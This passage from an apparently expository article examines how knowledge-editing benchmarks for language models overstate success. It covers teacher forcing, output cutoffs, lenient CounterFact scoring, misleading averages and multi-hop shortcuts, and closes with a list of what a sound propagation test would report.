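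The repairs mainly help strong methods. With all 3,000 cases inserted, the auditors' text-based method, GWalk, rose from 39.6 to 71.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, almost entirely because the conflicts had been removed. In a test of 1,000 cases with Vicuna-7B, MeLLo rose only from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent.

The conflicts don't affect results from single-case edits, such as GPT-J's fall from 40.5 to 7.0 per cent after MEMIT, but the incomplete questions might. Before an edit changes Mohler's employer, a model can give the listed answer to the question about him without considering where he works, but after the edit it can't. At the extreme, GPT-J would have answered all 633 incomplete questions correctly before the edits and none after them. That would explain 21 points of the fall and leave at least 12 unexplained.

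### Scoring with part of the answer supplied

Recall scores can also be too high because many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the right answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but the model's first prediction is "Max". The test counts one error, then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model easily continues with "Conrad" and "Röntgen". If each name were one token, the model would score two thirds despite starting with the wrong name.

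Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such practices matter. They used edits to correct answers that models had got wrong, whereas most benchmarks replace true facts with false ones. On Llama-2-7B, six methods averaged 38.5 per cent under realistic conditions, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. One method scored 1.2 per cent, which lowers the average, but the best reached only 61.1 per cent.

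They then changed one condition at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above, and the scores are percentages.

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
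| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Output no longer cut to the length of the right answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Teacher forcing added 8 to 14 points for these methods, and cutting the output short added 18 to 23. Without that cutoff, edited models often repeated the answer or continued with something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions, but their results matter for measuring propagation. If a study measures recall with teacher forcing and consequences with free answers, some of the gap between the two scores comes from the difference in scoring. Shi's tests don't supply any answer tokens, but on MQuAKE they normally cut off the output after ten tokens and accept the right answer anywhere among them, which can hide later errors.

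CounterFact's usual test is lenient in another way, since an edit passes if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. When He and colleagues wrote a fact into six layers, the edited model scored 100 per cent on this test. But its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, was 290, compared with 621 when they edited a single layer.

### One average for two kinds of question

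In Shi's standard set for Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 answers are the inserted object itself. Many two-hop chains in MQuAKE have edits to both facts (536 of 1,135 in the corrected version), and these also end in an inserted object. If A is accuracy on those 241 questions and B is accuracy on the other 59, the average is

(241·A + 59·B) / 300.

With 81 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, fine-tuning averages 71 per cent. Doubling B to 60 per cent would add only 6 points, about as much as raising A from 81 to 88 per cent. The average can even reverse the order of two methods, as it does here for Qwen2.5:

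| Method | Standard average (%) | 213 questions with first-hop edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 |
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 30 |

Fine-tuned facts propagate worse to the next step from a new fact, though someone who saw only the first column would conclude that they propagate far better.

Averages also depend on how researchers weight the groups. For edits to layer 5, He and colleagues report an average of 16.1 per cent, which weights the two groups equally even though 240 questions had first-hop edits and 359 had second-hop edits. Weighting every question equally gives 13.7 per cent.

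### False successes and false failures

Models answer some two-hop questions correctly through a direct association between the first and last entities. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 20 per cent of failures after multi-hop edits to such shortcuts. The two entities in those failures tended to have appeared together more often. A shortcut raises the score before an edit and lowers it afterwards, so the drop can overstate how much reasoning the edit disrupted.

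Shi checked for shortcuts by replacing the subject of a question with one that has a different bridge entity. The unedited model still gave the original answer to 7.9 per cent of the changed questions. Gu and colleagues checked the intermediate answers instead, but this works only when the model writes out its steps in a fixed format.

A test also can't detect models that give the inserted object too readily if that object is the right answer to every prompt. Models gave it too readily in the "is not" tests by Liu and colleagues.

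Artificial training conditions can also produce failures, as Balesni and colleagues warn about their own experiments. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. BRACE puts a description before each name, which takes up space in the answer. With BRACE, Llama-3-8B scored 49 per cent on the standard questions when Shi cut answers off after ten tokens, and 70 per cent when Shi scored the first sentence of a longer answer.

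### What a sound test would report

A sound test of propagation would report the following:

- the facts it holds constant and their date, with separate scores for consequences that are only probable
- recall of each fact in the chain, and accuracy on the consequence, both measured on freely generated answers with the same stopping rule
- separate results for edits to the first hop, the second hop and both, with the number of questions and the uncertainty (fine-tuning's 30 per cent on Qwen2.5 has a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 36)
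- accuracy on the same chains before the edit, and with the new fact in the prompt
- results on questions with a different subject, and on questions where the new object would be wrong
- the share of test answers that already appear in the training text
- how many neighbouring and unrelated facts the model still knows.

Shi's study comes closest to this standard, but it relies on the corrected MQuAKE, where about a fifth of the questions may still be incomplete. That figure is approximate because the auditors used lists of synonyms to search for missing relations, and may have flagged some questions that were only worded unusually.
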